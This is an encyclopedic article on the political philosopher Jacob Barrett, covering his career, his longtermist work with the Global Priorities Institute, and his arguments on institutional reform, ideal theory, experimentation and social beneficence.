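# Jacob Barrett: career and political philosophy

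## Barrett's career and route to longtermism

Jacob Barrett is a political philosopher at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee, who writes mostly about how societies can improve their institutions. Philosophers use "institution" here to mean any rule-governed social practice, including laws, government policies, informal norms and conventions. Barrett's Vanderbilt staff profile, *Jacob Barrett*, lists the titles of assistant professor of philosophy, assistant professor of political science, and S. Family Dean's Faculty Fellow in Social Justice.

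In the profile, Barrett describes the work as "philosophy, politics and economics", which means applying the tools and evidence of social science to moral and political questions. Most of it concerns reform: what makes institutions better or worse, how they change, and when individuals should help change them. Barrett also wants to approach these questions from "a long-term and expansive perspective" that includes people in other societies, non-human animals and future generations. The interest in future generations seems to have come later than the rest. It connects Barrett to longtermism, the view that positively affecting the long-term future is among the key moral priorities of our time.

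### Education and posts

Barrett earned a BA in philosophy from Queen's University in 2013 and a PhD from the University of Arizona in 2020. According to the University of Arizona's *Jacob Barrett*, Gerald Gaus advised his dissertation, "Social Ideals and Social Reform". Gaus worked on public justification, the requirement that laws or institutions be justifiable to all reasonable people living under them, given their differing values.

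*Jacob Barrett CV* (2023) is the fullest record of these years. At Arizona, Barrett taught courses on topics from neuroethics to the social contract, held a dissertation fellowship in 2018–2019, and won a prize for outstanding graduate student in 2020. Barrett published six journal articles in 2019 and 2020, unusually many for someone just finishing a doctorate.

Barrett then moved to Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, as a postdoctoral fellow from 2020 to 2021 and a senior research fellow from 2021 to August 2023. Alongside both posts, Barrett held an unpaid research fellowship in politics at Nuffield College, Oxford. Barrett started at Vanderbilt in August 2023. The university's announcement of new faculty, *Thirty five leading scholars join College of Arts and Science faculty* (2023), described Barrett as applying scientific tools and evidence to moral and political questions, and its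 one-line description of Barrett's field does not mention future generations.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute, which has since closed, described its work as "foundational academic research on how to do the most good". It meant impartial good, in which a benefit counts equally whoever receives it. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists favoured questions that other academics were unlikely to study.

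The institute was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and argument, how to help others as much as possible. IAI's speaker biography, *Hilary Greaves*, describes the institute as a research centre for effective altruism. Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, was its founding director from 2017 to 2022. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, provided some of its funding. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* lists four general-support grants between 2021 and October 2023, totalling about $11.2 million.

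The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its closing page dates its founding to 2018 and gives no reason for the closure. Political philosophy was a small part of the institute's work. The page lists only six papers under that heading, compared with dozens on the ethics of future generations and decision theory. Barrett wrote or co-wrote two of the six, and Andreas T. Schmidt of the University of Groningen, Barrett's main co-author on longtermism, wrote or co-wrote two more.

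### The argument for longtermism

Philosophers distinguish weak longtermism, the view that positively affecting the long-term future is one key moral priority among others, from strong longtermism, the view that it is the key priority. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism and worked at the institute, made much the same distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He had a practical reason for defending only the weaker claim in public. Society spends so little on safeguarding future generations (he guessed 0.1%) that both views lead to the same recommendation for now, which is to do more.

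The basic argument for longtermism has three steps. First, future people matter morally, and being born later does not make their suffering or happiness count for less. Second, there may be very many of them. Third, people alive today can sometimes predictably affect how those future lives go, or whether they are lived at all.

The second step introduces the large numbers. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill estimate that there will be 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future lives if humanity stays on Earth, equivalent to ten billion lives a century for a million years. If a policy lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a billion, it is worth 100,000 lives in expectation (10^14 × 10^-9 = 10^5), even though it will almost certainly make no difference.

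Few philosophers deny that future people matter at all, and most of the dispute is over the other two steps. The estimate of 10^14 assumes that humanity lasts, and it may not. If every century carries the same probability r of extinction, the expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is (1 − r)/r. If r is one in ten, that is nine centuries, or about 9 × 10^10 lives at the same birth rate, which is more than a thousand times fewer. David Thorstad, another philosopher who worked at the institute, makes an objection of this kind in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023). Someone who thinks that extinction is a serious danger in every century therefore has reason to expect a short future, and so a smaller benefit from surviving this century. Longtermists need a separate argument that the danger will fall sharply at some point.

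The third step faces a different problem, because it is unclear how anyone could know what an action taken today will do in a thousand years. Christian Tarsney addressed this problem in "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" (2023), which is also on the institute's list. The problem is most serious for ordinary individual actions, whose effects seem to fade or become impossible to trace. It is less clear whether the problem is as serious for laws and constitutions, and Barrett's contribution with Schmidt starts from that question.

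### From social reform to the distant future

Barrett had not published as a longtermist before arriving in Oxford, and none of the earlier papers or talks has longtermism or future generations in its title. The first talk on reform that Barrett lists is "Social Reform in a Complex World", given at a conference in New Orleans in 2018. The article of the same name, published in 2020, is about how to plan reform when nobody can foresee how a complex society will respond. The other early papers are about equality, punishment, moral responsibility and comparisons of welfare between people.

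The nearest thing to an early hint of Barrett's interest in longtermism is a reading group on the history of philosophy that Barrett ran at Arizona. The group read Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian who held that when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness. This is weak evidence, because Sidgwick is standard reading for moral philosophers and the group also read Kant, Hume, Dewey and *The Federalist Papers*.

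At Oxford, Barrett organised a quarterly reading and research group between 2020 and 2022. Its eight topics included "Institutions and Longtermism" and "Justice and the Good", and the group also discussed global governance and how future generations might be represented. Two other topics were "Critiques of Effective Altruism" and "Public Critiques of Longtermism", which suggests that Barrett took the objections seriously from early on.

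Two working papers followed in September 2022. In *Social Beneficence*, Barrett (2022) challenged the common assumption that justice is the first virtue of institutions and takes priority over doing good. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) proposed a research field built on "institutional longtermism", which they defined as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority whenever people build or shape institutions. In a later version of the same essay, *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) gave a milder definition, which requires only that very long-term effects carry significant weight when we evaluate institutions. The groups on "Justice and the Good" and "Institutions and Longtermism" look like preparation for the two working papers, but the CV gives only one span of dates for the whole series, so the groups may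 have grown out of the papers instead.

The order of events is on record, but Barrett appears to have published no explanation for the turn to longtermism. At least two explanations would fit, and both could be true. One is that the institute existed to support work of this kind, and researchers on short contracts often write about what their employer studies. Another is that someone who already cared about how institutions change over decades may have needed only to look further ahead.

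"Turn" may also be too strong a word. While at Oxford, Barrett kept publishing on subjects that have little to do with the distant future, including ideology critique, ideal justice and the measurement of well-being.

### Collaborators

Barrett usually writes alone. The CV has five co-written works, with four co-authors, and Barrett is first author on all but one of them.

Gaus, who has since died, wrote a chapter with Barrett on the limits of law as an instrument of reform (2020). Barrett wrote "Social Experimentation in an Unjust World" (2023) with Allen Buchanan, an emeritus professor at Duke University. Barrett and Sarah Raskoff wrote "Ethical Veganism and Free Riding" (2023), which gives a new argument for a duty to go vegan. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, lists a forthcoming reply to that paper. Schmidt is the only one of the four who has written two papers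 with Barrett, the 2022 research agenda and "Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification" (2024).

Greaves and Thorstad are co-editors rather than co-authors. Thorstad has also moved to Vanderbilt, whose *Faculty* page lists him, Barrett and Raskoff in the philosophy department.

### *Essays on Longtermism*

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism: Present Action for the Distant Future*, a collection by philosophers and economists that Oxford University Press published in 2025. It includes "The Case for Strong Longtermism" and the agenda that Schmidt and Barrett wrote for political philosophy. Other chapters address particular difficulties, such as Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson's chapter on what happens to longtermism if the world is infinite. "Minimal and Expansive Longtermism", according to its abstract on PhilPeople, starts from the point that the standard case for longtermism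 covers only a small set of risks and choices, which leaves open how much else longtermism should govern.

The volume's contributors include doubters of longtermism, and one of its editors, Thorstad, is also a doubter. His "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" (2024) is another attack on the kind of calculation set out above. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden ask whether reducing extinction risk is uniquely cost-effective and answer in their subtitle, "Not in Standard Population Models". Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes and find a "Limited Role" for longtermism, according to the title listed on PhilPeople. Another chapter, "Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People", considers the complaints that future individuals might have rather than the usual question of how much good an action produces, according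 to its abstract on PhilPeople.

This disagreement is real, but much of it is among colleagues. Alexandrie, Thornley and Thorstad all worked at the institute, and Eden was an affiliate. A reader who thinks the whole project rests on a mistake about what morality is for would probably want to read harsher critics.

### Talks and papers since 2023

Barrett's 2023 CV lists two talks that bear directly on Barrett's mature position. Barrett was due to give one of them, "The Case for Weak Longtermism", at a London workshop that year. No paper with that title appears in the institute's final list or among the recent publications in PhilPeople's *Vanderbilt University Department of Philosophy*. The title suggests that Barrett accepts the more modest version of longtermism, but a title alone is not strong evidence of that.

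*In Defence of Moderation*, a later paper (Barrett 2024), provides better evidence. In it, Barrett argues against what decision theorists call fanaticism. A fanatical theory holds that for any guaranteed benefit, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger finite benefit that would be worth giving up the guaranteed one to gamble on at that probability. Multiplying benefits by their probabilities leads to this conclusion. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^16 lives has an expected value of 10,000 lives, so it beats saving 1,000 people for sure.

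There are serious arguments for fanaticism, though almost everyone finds it hard to believe. One is a continuum argument. Trading a certain benefit for a very slightly less probable but vastly larger one looks like an improvement, and so does each further trade of the same kind. After many such trades, the chooser holds a minute chance of something enormous. According to other arguments, anyone who refuses to be fanatical will choose inconsistently, either at a single time or over a series of choices. Barrett replies that some of these arguments count against only the less plausible forms of moderation, and that the others also raise problems for fanatics. If the second reply works, the arguments favor neither side, and Barrett thinks the common-sense view may then stand.

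This matters for longtermism because the strong version can rely on such multiplication. A moderate has to ask whether the probability of making a difference is large enough to take seriously. Many longtermists would say it is, at least for the larger risks, so moderation doesn't refute them. But it does mean the size of the future can't settle the question by itself.

The second talk did become an article, *Philanthropy for the Disenfranchised*, which *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has published online ahead of print. It concerns the conflict between large-scale giving and democracy. Philanthropy distributes power in proportion to wealth, often to people who are unelected and unaccountable. Yet it does a great deal of good, and hardly anyone wants to abolish it. Barrett proposes encouraging giving on behalf of the disenfranchised, which can complement democracy instead of competing with it.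 Barrett's Vanderbilt profile singles out people in other societies, animals and future generations, none of whom have a vote, so they are presumably the sort of beneficiaries Barrett has in mind. Barrett presents the resulting programme of reform as an alternative both to democratising philanthropy and to effective altruism, and so is not a simple advocate of effective altruism, despite having spent several years at an institute close to that movement.

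Barrett's other recent work returns to older interests. According to PhilPeople, Barrett published the final version of "Social Beneficence" and two other articles in 2025. One examines the "diversity trumps ability" theorem, which holds that under certain conditions a varied group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. In April 2026, Barrett published *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, a short book on the subject of the dissertation. Barrett (2026) asks what use political philosophers have for a picture of perfect justice, whether as a benchmark for comparing societies, a target for long-term reform, or a gauge of how people may respond to injustice. Barrett concludes that it is not especially well suited to any of these jobs, but that philosophers should keep developing it as one line of research among many.

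## Reforming institutions in a complex world

Barrett's doubts about perfect justice predate the 2026 book. In *Social Reform in a Complex World* (2020), Barrett asked how philosophers should work out which reforms to recommend, and criticized two common methods. Problem solving means diagnosing particular injustices and proposing narrowly targeted remedies. Ideal theory means identifying the most just set of institutions a society could ever reach and treating it as the long-term goal of reform. Barrett thinks that, because institutions interact, problem solving is too short-sighted and ideal theory requires knowledge nobody has.

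### How good remedies combine badly

Barrett's argument starts from the premise that judging a reform requires predicting what it will do and then deciding whether the result is just. For a minimum wage, the prediction covers things like unemployment, prices and the distribution of income. Whether those changes make society more just depends on one's theory of justice. Barrett lets readers supply their own theory and focuses the article on the prediction.

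Barrett's next premise is that two institutions together often have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, which Barrett calls combinatorial complexity. In one hypothetical example, generous welfare programmes and open borders might each make a society more just, but having both might be disastrous if new arrivals overwhelmed the programmes. Colour-blind policies may likewise seem fair in isolation but entrench racial inequalities that other institutions produce.

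Laws also interact with informal norms, as Barrett discussed at length in the joint chapter with Gerald Gaus, Barrett's doctoral advisor. People respect criminal prohibitions only where they already have a norm of obeying the law. A law that conflicts too sharply with other norms is hard to enforce, and sometimes it strengthens the behaviour it was meant to stop.

The order of reforms matters too, because one change can help or hinder the next. Barrett calls this transitional complexity. Even if open borders and generous welfare would work well together, opening the borders first might reduce public support for welfare and so prevent the second reform. Some reforms create interest groups that defend them against further change. Others provoke a backlash, as Prohibition and the Fugitive Slave Act did in the United States.

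As an invented example, suppose a society's institutions score 10 for justice. Reform A alone would raise the score to 12 and reform B alone would raise it to 13, but both together would lower it to 7. A reformer who studies each reform separately will recommend both, expecting a score of 10 + 2 + 3 = 15, and will leave the society less just.

Checking the results after each reform helps, but only partly. If the society adopts A first, it sits at 12. Adding B would lower it to 7 and repealing A would return it to 10. Either step looks like a mistake, so the society stays at 12 even though 13 was possible.

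### Why the ideal is a poor guide

Ideal theorists conclude that reformers should work out what the best possible society would be before they start. Barrett agrees that short-term improvements can lead away from that society. If every improvement led towards it, problem solvers would get there without needing a picture of it. The ideal is useful only if following it sometimes means giving up an improvement people could have now.

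It can't do this by serving as a template. Suppose, to extend the example, that the ideal society contains A, B and a further reform C, and scores 20. A society with A and B resembles the ideal more closely than a society with B alone, but scores 7 instead of 13. Barrett therefore counts a reform as progress towards the ideal if it makes reaching the ideal more likely or brings it sooner.

Whether the society at 13 should go down to 7 in the hope of reaching 20 depends on the probability, p, that C eventually follows. If the society otherwise stays at 7, the gamble is worth 20p + 7(1 − p) on average, which beats a certain 13 only if p is above 6/13, or about 46%. If the ideal scored only 14, p would have to be above about 86%. This calculation is biased towards the gamble because it leaves out the years spent at 7 and assumes that the society can't reach the ideal by staying at 13.

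Barrett argues that nobody can estimate these numbers well enough. One reason is that larger changes are harder to predict. Economists can check their models of the minimum wage and corporate tax against what happens when governments raise either one. Predicting the effect of changing both is harder, because the errors in each prediction carry over into the prediction of how the changes interact. Economists have little to check their models against for a wholly redesigned economy, such as market socialism, and nothing for a society that has also ended racial, gender and global injustice.

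The effects of reform are even harder to predict further into the future. A forecast has to include how people will respond to each change, how others will respond to them, and which inventions and shocks will intervene. Barrett doubts that anyone could have foreseen the institutional effects of the printing press or the world wars. In the 2026 book, Barrett cites evidence that even the most talented forecasters, who can do surprisingly well five to ten years ahead, do little better than chance much beyond that.

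### What comes from Gaus

Much of this argument comes from Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), which treats the pursuit of perfect justice as a search through a complex system. Gaus gave a shorter version in a later essay, "Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems". In it, a society has to decide how to run public goods, private goods, incomes and employment. It can leave each of the four to a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which makes 3^4 = 81 possible societies. With ten things to run, there would be 59,049.

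In Gaus's example, a society where a bureaucracy supplies public goods and markets handle everything else scores 50. A market socialist's ideal, which scores 100, leaves private goods to the market and puts the rest to a vote. Voting on public goods would make the society more like the ideal, but might cut its score to 40 because the rich could dominate the vote. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes might raise the score to 60, but Gaus thinks it would lead away from the ideal by empowering an expert elite. He calls this dilemma "The Choice" and says it becomes practically certain to arise as institutions and the links between them multiply.

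Barrett accepts this picture of interacting institutions and Gaus's account of how errors grow as a model moves further from existing societies. They differ mainly on what counts as getting closer to the ideal. Gaus's map places societies with similar institutions near each other, so a society approaches the ideal by becoming more like it. Barrett objects that a society might copy half of the ideal and provoke a backlash that prevents it from achieving the other half.

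Barrett's argument considerably strengthens the case against ideal theory. Gaus doubts that anyone can tell how just a very different society would be. David Wiens, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has argued that adopting an ideal as a long-term objective can't be expected to guide us to the best feasible society. Barrett adds that even someone who knew which society was ideal couldn't tell which reforms would lead there. It is hard to see what would answer this objection, though better economics might partly answer Gaus's.

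### Institutions that get better at improving

Barrett's alternative relies on people being better at judging a reform after trying it than before. Problem solvers should keep proposing remedies, but as hypotheses to test. Theorists should also ask how to make institutions progressive, meaning good at improving themselves over time, not progressive in the party-political sense. A progressive society tries many promising solutions, keeps only those that work, and learns from both the successes and the failures.

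This sometimes means choosing a reform that does less good now because people will learn more from it. It also means counting difficulty of reversal against a reform. In the invented example, a progressive society might try A in one region, B in another and both in a third. If the third region can spot the problem and repeal one reform within a year, the mistake does little harm. If an interest group has formed to defend the combination by then, the region may remain at 7 for decades.

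However, Barrett thinks a reform that solves a real injustice should be hard to undo for as long as it keeps working. He hopes for institutions under which successful reforms become entrenched and failed ones provoke resistance. This is an ambitious goal, and the 2020 article is much clearer about why such institutions would be valuable than about how to build them.

Barrett describes two models for trying out reforms. Under experimental democracy, citizens deliberate and vote on which reforms to try, monitor the results, and vote again on which to keep. Under polycentricity, which Gaus favoured, different jurisdictions or social groups try different rules at the same time and learn from one another. Barrett sees the disagreement as mostly one of emphasis and doesn't take a side.

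An obvious objection is that if nobody knows the route to an ideally just society, nobody knows the route to an ideally progressive one either. Barrett replies that reformers don't need to look that far ahead. They can find and fix particular obstacles to learning, just as problem solvers fix particular injustices. For example, politicians have an incentive to oversell their reforms and then prevent anyone from monitoring the results, and a society can work on this problem without a theory of perfect government.

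The reply is good but incomplete. Barrett also needs it to be true that small gains in learning and flexibility usually lead to more justice later, which is itself a claim about the long run. Barrett's reason is that a society that understands its institutions better is better placed to improve them. The argument also requires the world to be too complex for anyone to track progress towards an ideal, but not so complex that deliberate reform is hopeless. Barrett cites the history of successful reforms as evidence that reform is not hopeless, which seems fair. Exactly where the world falls between these extremes is an open question. The "patient" longtermist reform that Barrett later defended with Schmidt builds on this argument.

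### Experiments in an unjust society

Learning more about institutions helps justice only if people use the knowledge well. Barrett and Buchanan (2023) took up this problem in *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World*. They begin with a broader case for experiments than the one in the 2020 article, which had set aside the question of what to aim at. Experiments can show people which goals are worth pursuing as well as how to reach them. For example, a town might shorten the working week to create jobs and discover that it creates few but that people greatly value the time with their families.

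Barrett and Buchanan then identify four ways experimentation can fail. An experiment may not yield relevant information (the information problem). The 2020 article gives one reason: a radical experiment changes so many things at once that it is hard to say what caused the result, while a small one may not work the same way across a whole society. Societies may also never run the experiments that would teach them most (the selection bias problem). Even when an experiment yields useful information, people may not use it well (the uptake problem). Finally, some experiments carry unacceptable risks.

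Injustice can make all four problems worse. Powerful groups can block a trial that threatens their position, or ignore its results. If officials don't listen to the people a policy harms, they will record it as a success. The risks may also fall on those least able to refuse them, and Barrett had already ruled out experiments that systematically burden disadvantaged groups. Barrett and Buchanan conclude that in a severely unjust society, experimentation might even be a regressive force.

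This seriously qualifies the earlier view. In 2020 Barrett treated a greater capacity to learn as generally good for justice. On the later view, whether it is good depends on who is learning and what they want, because an efficient tyranny can also learn by running careful experiments in controlling its subjects.

Barrett and Buchanan say we should expect less from experiments without giving up on them, and work on the conditions that make them useful, above all by remedying or mitigating the injustices that get in the way. A society was supposed to learn from experiments which remedies work, but it can probably start without them, because some of the relevant injustices are already obvious, such as excluding the people affected by a policy from any say in judging it. Each injustice it reduces should make the next experiment a little more trustworthy, though the societies that most need reform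 will find it hardest to start.

### Carroll's defence of ideal theory

Jeffrey Carroll replied to the 2020 article in "Ideal Theory for a Complex World" (2022), which PhilArchive lists as a paper in *Res Publica*. Carroll grants that some ideal theorists have underestimated complexity, but argues that ideal theory has several ways of coping with it, which are enough together even though none fully succeeds alone. Carroll also considers the worry that the best society to aim for keeps changing as circumstances change. Carroll thinks this worry undermines a fixed ideal but not a "dynamic" one, which theorists revise as they go.

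The idea comes from Carroll's doctoral dissertation, *Dynamic Ideal Theory* (2021), in which Carroll rejected static ideals, partly because human theorists have limited knowledge. A. John Simmons advised the dissertation, and Barrett quotes Simmons's warnings about short-sighted reform when setting out the case for ideal theory.

This mostly doesn't answer Barrett's argument about what we can know. Carroll shows that ideal theorists can admit uncertainty and change their minds, but Barrett's argument was about whether a guess at the ideal is ever good enough to justify giving up a more certain improvement. Calling the guess provisional doesn't make it more reliable. If anything, it makes the sacrifice harder to defend, because a society that expects to revise its ideal has less reason to give up much for a step towards the current one. Some steps also can't be reversed, and by the time the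 theorist has a better ideal, the society may no longer be able to reach it. Barrett makes much the same response in the 2026 book.

Carroll has a better case where the sacrifice is small. If adopting both reforms in the invented example lowered the score from 13 to only 12.5, a 7% chance of going on to reach 20 would be enough to justify it. Barrett can answer that if people are truly ignorant, the step is as likely to lead away from the ideal as towards it, so even a small loss is too much. But Barrett doesn't think people are quite that ignorant. The 2026 book allows that judgments about the ideal can carry mild weight, mainly in close cases, and that thinking about ideal societies can suggest reforms nobody had considered. The 2020 article gave ideal theory "little (if any) place" in thinking about reform.

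The remaining dispute is largely about how big these trade-offs are, and nobody has good figures. Wiens, Keith Hankins and Ryan Muldoon think the usual philosophical methods are too speculative to settle it, and they propose a framework for more structured thought experiments instead.

In "Deviating from the Ideal" (2023), Barrett argued that even theorists who give up the ideal as a goal should not use it as a standard of comparison, on which one society is more just than another if it falls less far short of perfection. If they measure the shortfall by comparing institutions, they face the same problem as with A and B, because the society more like the ideal can be less just. If they measure it by something that matters in itself, such as the amount of oppression, they no longer need the ideal. The judges of a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest, in Barrett's example, need to know what Chaplin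 looks like, but anyone who can tell which of two societies is more oppressive can compare them without first describing a society with no oppression.

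## Beneficence as a virtue of institutions

In his articles on reform, Barrett lets readers supply their own theory of justice, but he assumes that reformers aim for justice. He questions that assumption in "Social Beneficence". The assumption owes much to John Rawls, who wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "justice is the first virtue of social institutions". Rawls argued that just as people should reject a false theory however elegant it is, they should reform or abolish unjust laws however efficient they are, and tolerate an injustice only to avoid a greater one. He conceded that he had probably put this too strongly.

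Barrett objects that political philosophers treat a softened version of this claim as a starting point instead of arguing for it. Pablo Gilabert, for example, requires any account of justice to explain why justice normally overrides other considerations. Barrett wants philosophers to pay much more attention to social beneficence, meaning the promotion of welfare, as a virtue of institutions and not only of persons. Barrett uses "justice" in its usual sense, which covers concerns such as rights, fair distribution and freedom from oppression. Barrett thinks welfare matters more than people suppose, not that these concerns matter less. Barrett is arguing about which institutions a society should have, and leaves aside who has the authority to choose them.

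Others, including Goodin in *Why social justice is not all that matters* (2007), had already challenged Rawls's phrase. Barrett borrows several arguments from Goodin's later work.

### Five reasons for putting justice first

Barrett argues that the state may sometimes force people to be generous, though many philosophers think it may only force them to be just. Allen Buchanan pointed out in 1987 that governments seem justified in making people pay for clean air and national defence, even if nobody has a right to those goods. Barrett adds that the goods needn't benefit the people who pay. It seems fine to force a bystander to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond, a standard case of beneficence. And although fairness is a matter of justice, it would be odd to force an aunt to divide her presents fairly among the children.

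Jessica Flanigan disagrees about the pond case, holding that forcing someone to help violates their rights. This would explain why the bystander seems to deserve compensation for ruined clothes. Christian Barry and Emily McTernan answer that a bystander who knew about the child and simply refused to help deserves nothing. Flanigan still accepts that forcing the rescue is right, all things considered, when the stakes are high enough, which is all Barrett needs for his argument.

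Gilabert also suggests that justice is logically prior to beneficence, because people can be generous only with what is theirs, and justice settles who owns what. If so, the two can never conflict. Barrett responds with the example of a hacker who steals a fortune from a billionaire, who would have spent it on a yacht, and gives it to effective charities. The theft may be unjust and it may be wrong, but it would be strange to deny that the donation was beneficent. One can define "beneficence" to exclude the donation, but that wouldn't settle whether the hacker should have stolen the money and given it away.

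A more promising argument relies on the difference between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty, such as keeping a promise, applies on every occasion. An imperfect duty, such as giving to charity, leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it. Perfect duties also tend to be directed, meaning that one person owes them to another and wrongs that person by breaking them. An undirected duty is owed to nobody in particular. If I give nothing to charity this year, for example, no particular stranger can say that I owed them the money.

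Barrett uses an example to test whether this difference gives justice priority. You have promised to meet someone, and on the way a billionaire offers to donate a million dollars to effective charities, enough to save around 200 lives, if you will stop and chat. You should probably stop, even though you owe the meeting to a particular person and don't owe the chat to anyone. Anyone who disagrees can imagine a more trivial appointment or a larger donation. The person you kept waiting has a complaint, but as Goodin says, you can answer it by showing that something more important was at stake. So whether a duty is owed to a particular person doesn't determine how strong it is.

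This seems right, but a duty could still carry extra weight because it is directed. Even if that made the promise count ten times as much, 200 lives would easily outweigh a missed appointment. Defenders of justice can still believe that wronging someone is especially bad, as long as they don't think it is infinitely bad.

Rights raise the same issue, because saying that someone has a right to something often means only that others have a directed duty to provide it. Some philosophers hold that rights are also unusually strong. The libertarian Robert Nozick treated them as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of good results, though he left open an exception for "catastrophic moral horror". Much of what people call justice doesn't work like a side constraint. Hardly anyone thinks a society must refuse an enormous gain in welfare because it would make the distribution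 of income slightly less fair. A strict libertarian may be able to ignore beneficence outside disasters, but that follows from a controversial theory of rights, not from the idea of justice.

The remaining view is that justice is for institutions and beneficence is for individuals. Barrett suspects that this view rests partly on an ambiguity Aristotle noticed, between justice as the whole of virtue towards others and justice as one part of it. If "just institutions" means the best institutions all things considered, then justice is by definition the only thing that matters, but it may include welfare.

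Barrett also argues that imperfect duties need institutions more than perfect duties do. If people can choose when to help, they find excuses to put it off. Even if everyone gives enough, some people in need may get help twice while others get none. A government can solve both problems by collecting taxes and coordinating the help. If each person should give away 10% of their income, for instance, the state could collect it, perhaps at higher rates from the rich. It would then have to decide whether to let taxpayers choose the cause.

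Barrett doesn't claim that any of these replies is especially surprising. Together they show that beneficence can outweigh justice, but not how often. David Miller, for example, accepts that people may have enforceable duties of humanity but thinks such duties are rare exceptions. If he is right, philosophers could keep treating justice as the default, but Barrett uses three cases to argue that they can't.

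### Global poverty

In 2017 about 9.2% of the world's population, nearly 700 million people, lived on less than $1.90 a day. Using figures from 2021, Barrett estimated that saving the life of someone in extreme poverty cost about $4,500. According to a 2018 book by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, the US government was willing to spend about $10 million to save one American life. By Barrett's estimate, that sum would save about 2,200 lives abroad.

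Barrett took the lower figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell (2021), and it has barely changed since. In GiveWell's November 2025 update, the average cost per life saved ranges from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets, for grants made from 2022 to 2024. The $10 million figure is roughly 2,900 times the first amount and 1,800 times the second. The American figure has probably risen with prices and incomes since 2018, which would widen the gap.

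The comparison is imperfect because the $10 million is the most the government will pay, while the other figures are what some unusually good programmes cost. A government that spent billions would run out of cheap opportunities, and GiveWell expects its own to become less cost-effective over time. But even if the price rose a hundredfold, to $450,000, the amount the government will pay to save one American would still save 22 people abroad. A state may also owe more to its own citizens than to foreigners, but to justify the present gap on that ground alone, it would have to value a citizen's life about 2,000 times as highly as a foreigner's.

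Since the work of Thomas Pogge, philosophers have argued at length about whether rich countries helped to cause global poverty, assuming that the answer determines whether these countries owe the poor anything as a matter of justice. Barrett thinks the debate is interesting but largely a distraction, because rich countries have overwhelming reason to help either way.

Barrett's institutional example is open borders, which some economists consider the most effective way to end global poverty. If they are right, anyone who objects on grounds of justice has to explain which claim of justice outweighs the basic needs of hundreds of millions of people. This is a fair challenge, but the case for open borders is much less secure than the case for malaria nets, and Barrett himself gave a reason for caution in 2020 with his example of open borders combining badly with generous welfare.

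### Factory farming

American farms slaughter about 9 billion chickens and 120 million pigs a year, and factory farms raise more than 98% of them. Workers sear off part of chicks' beaks with a hot blade and cut off piglets' tails without anaesthetic. Hatcheries kill about 260 million male chicks a year because they will never lay eggs.

Barrett argues that the suffering of billions of animals matters to politics, and that nobody has to settle first whether animals have claims of justice. That is a difficult question, which leads philosophers to ask whether animals can cooperate with humans, or whether a social contract could include them. For Barrett, the suffering is reason enough for stronger welfare laws and subsidies for meat alternatives, and perhaps for abolishing factory farms. Barrett thinks this holds even if reform made society somewhat less just, for example by placing a larger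 burden on poorer people.

It is harder to show that this suffering gives an individual shopper a reason to go vegan. In *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, Barrett and Raskoff (2023) describe a shop that orders 10,000 chickens a month, sells about 9,750, and cuts its order by 500 only if sales fall below 9,500. If sales always stay between 9,600 and 9,900, no single customer can make a difference. If there is also a 1% chance of a shock that makes every level of sales equally likely, each customer has a 1 in 50,000 chance of triggering the cut and saves a hundredth of a chicken on average, rather than the 1 in 500 chance and one chicken that one might expect. Real supply chains have several such buffers between farm and plate. When many people give up chicken, however, production does fall, on one estimate by about 0.76 birds for each one they forgo.

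Barrett and Raskoff conclude that people have a duty to go vegan because free riding is wrong. One unpaid fare makes no difference to a railway, but passengers should still pay, because the trains would stop if nobody did. Vegans together reduce animal suffering, and a meat-eater who values that result relies on other people to produce it. Meat-eaters who don't value it have the same duty, because callousness doesn't excuse them. Without such a duty, Barrett and Raskoff argue, farmers could release people from their obligations just by adding more slack to the supply chain. They allow that someone who finds strict veganism burdensome at family dinners may be justified in relaxing it there, but not when eating alone.

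In a forthcoming reply on PhilPeople, "Is Omnivorism a Form of Blameworthy Free Riding?", Alexander Schaefer objects that "free riding" is a technical term with no moral significance of its own. He argues that free riding is wrong only under certain conditions and concludes that the defence of veganism fails. Barrett and Raskoff do state conditions: the good must be important, the group must actually be producing it, and joining in must not be too burdensome, so the dispute is over whether these conditions are enough.

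They look weakest for people who don't care about animals. A fare dodger gets a train ride, but a meat-eater who is indifferent to animals gets nothing he wants from vegans. He may be doing something wrong, but "free riding" seems a strange name for it, so the comparison with fares gives less support. This doesn't affect the case for changing the law, because a ban on cages applies to every farm at once.

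### Human extinction

Many philosophers already count global poverty as a matter of justice, and some count animal suffering too. They could accept everything Barrett says about both and still put justice first. Barrett therefore looks for a case that even a very broad theory of justice can't cover, and chooses human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, counting permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, but Barrett doesn't rely on that number.

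The argument is that an injustice has to be an injustice to someone, who could complain of it. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so they can't complain and extinction does them no injustice. Yet the loss of their lives may be by far the largest part of what is bad about extinction, given the estimate of 10^14 future people that Barrett takes from Greaves and MacAskill. Beneficence, unlike justice, can take account of this loss. By contrast, if we left our descendants under a permanent totalitarian state, they would exist and could complain that we had wronged them.

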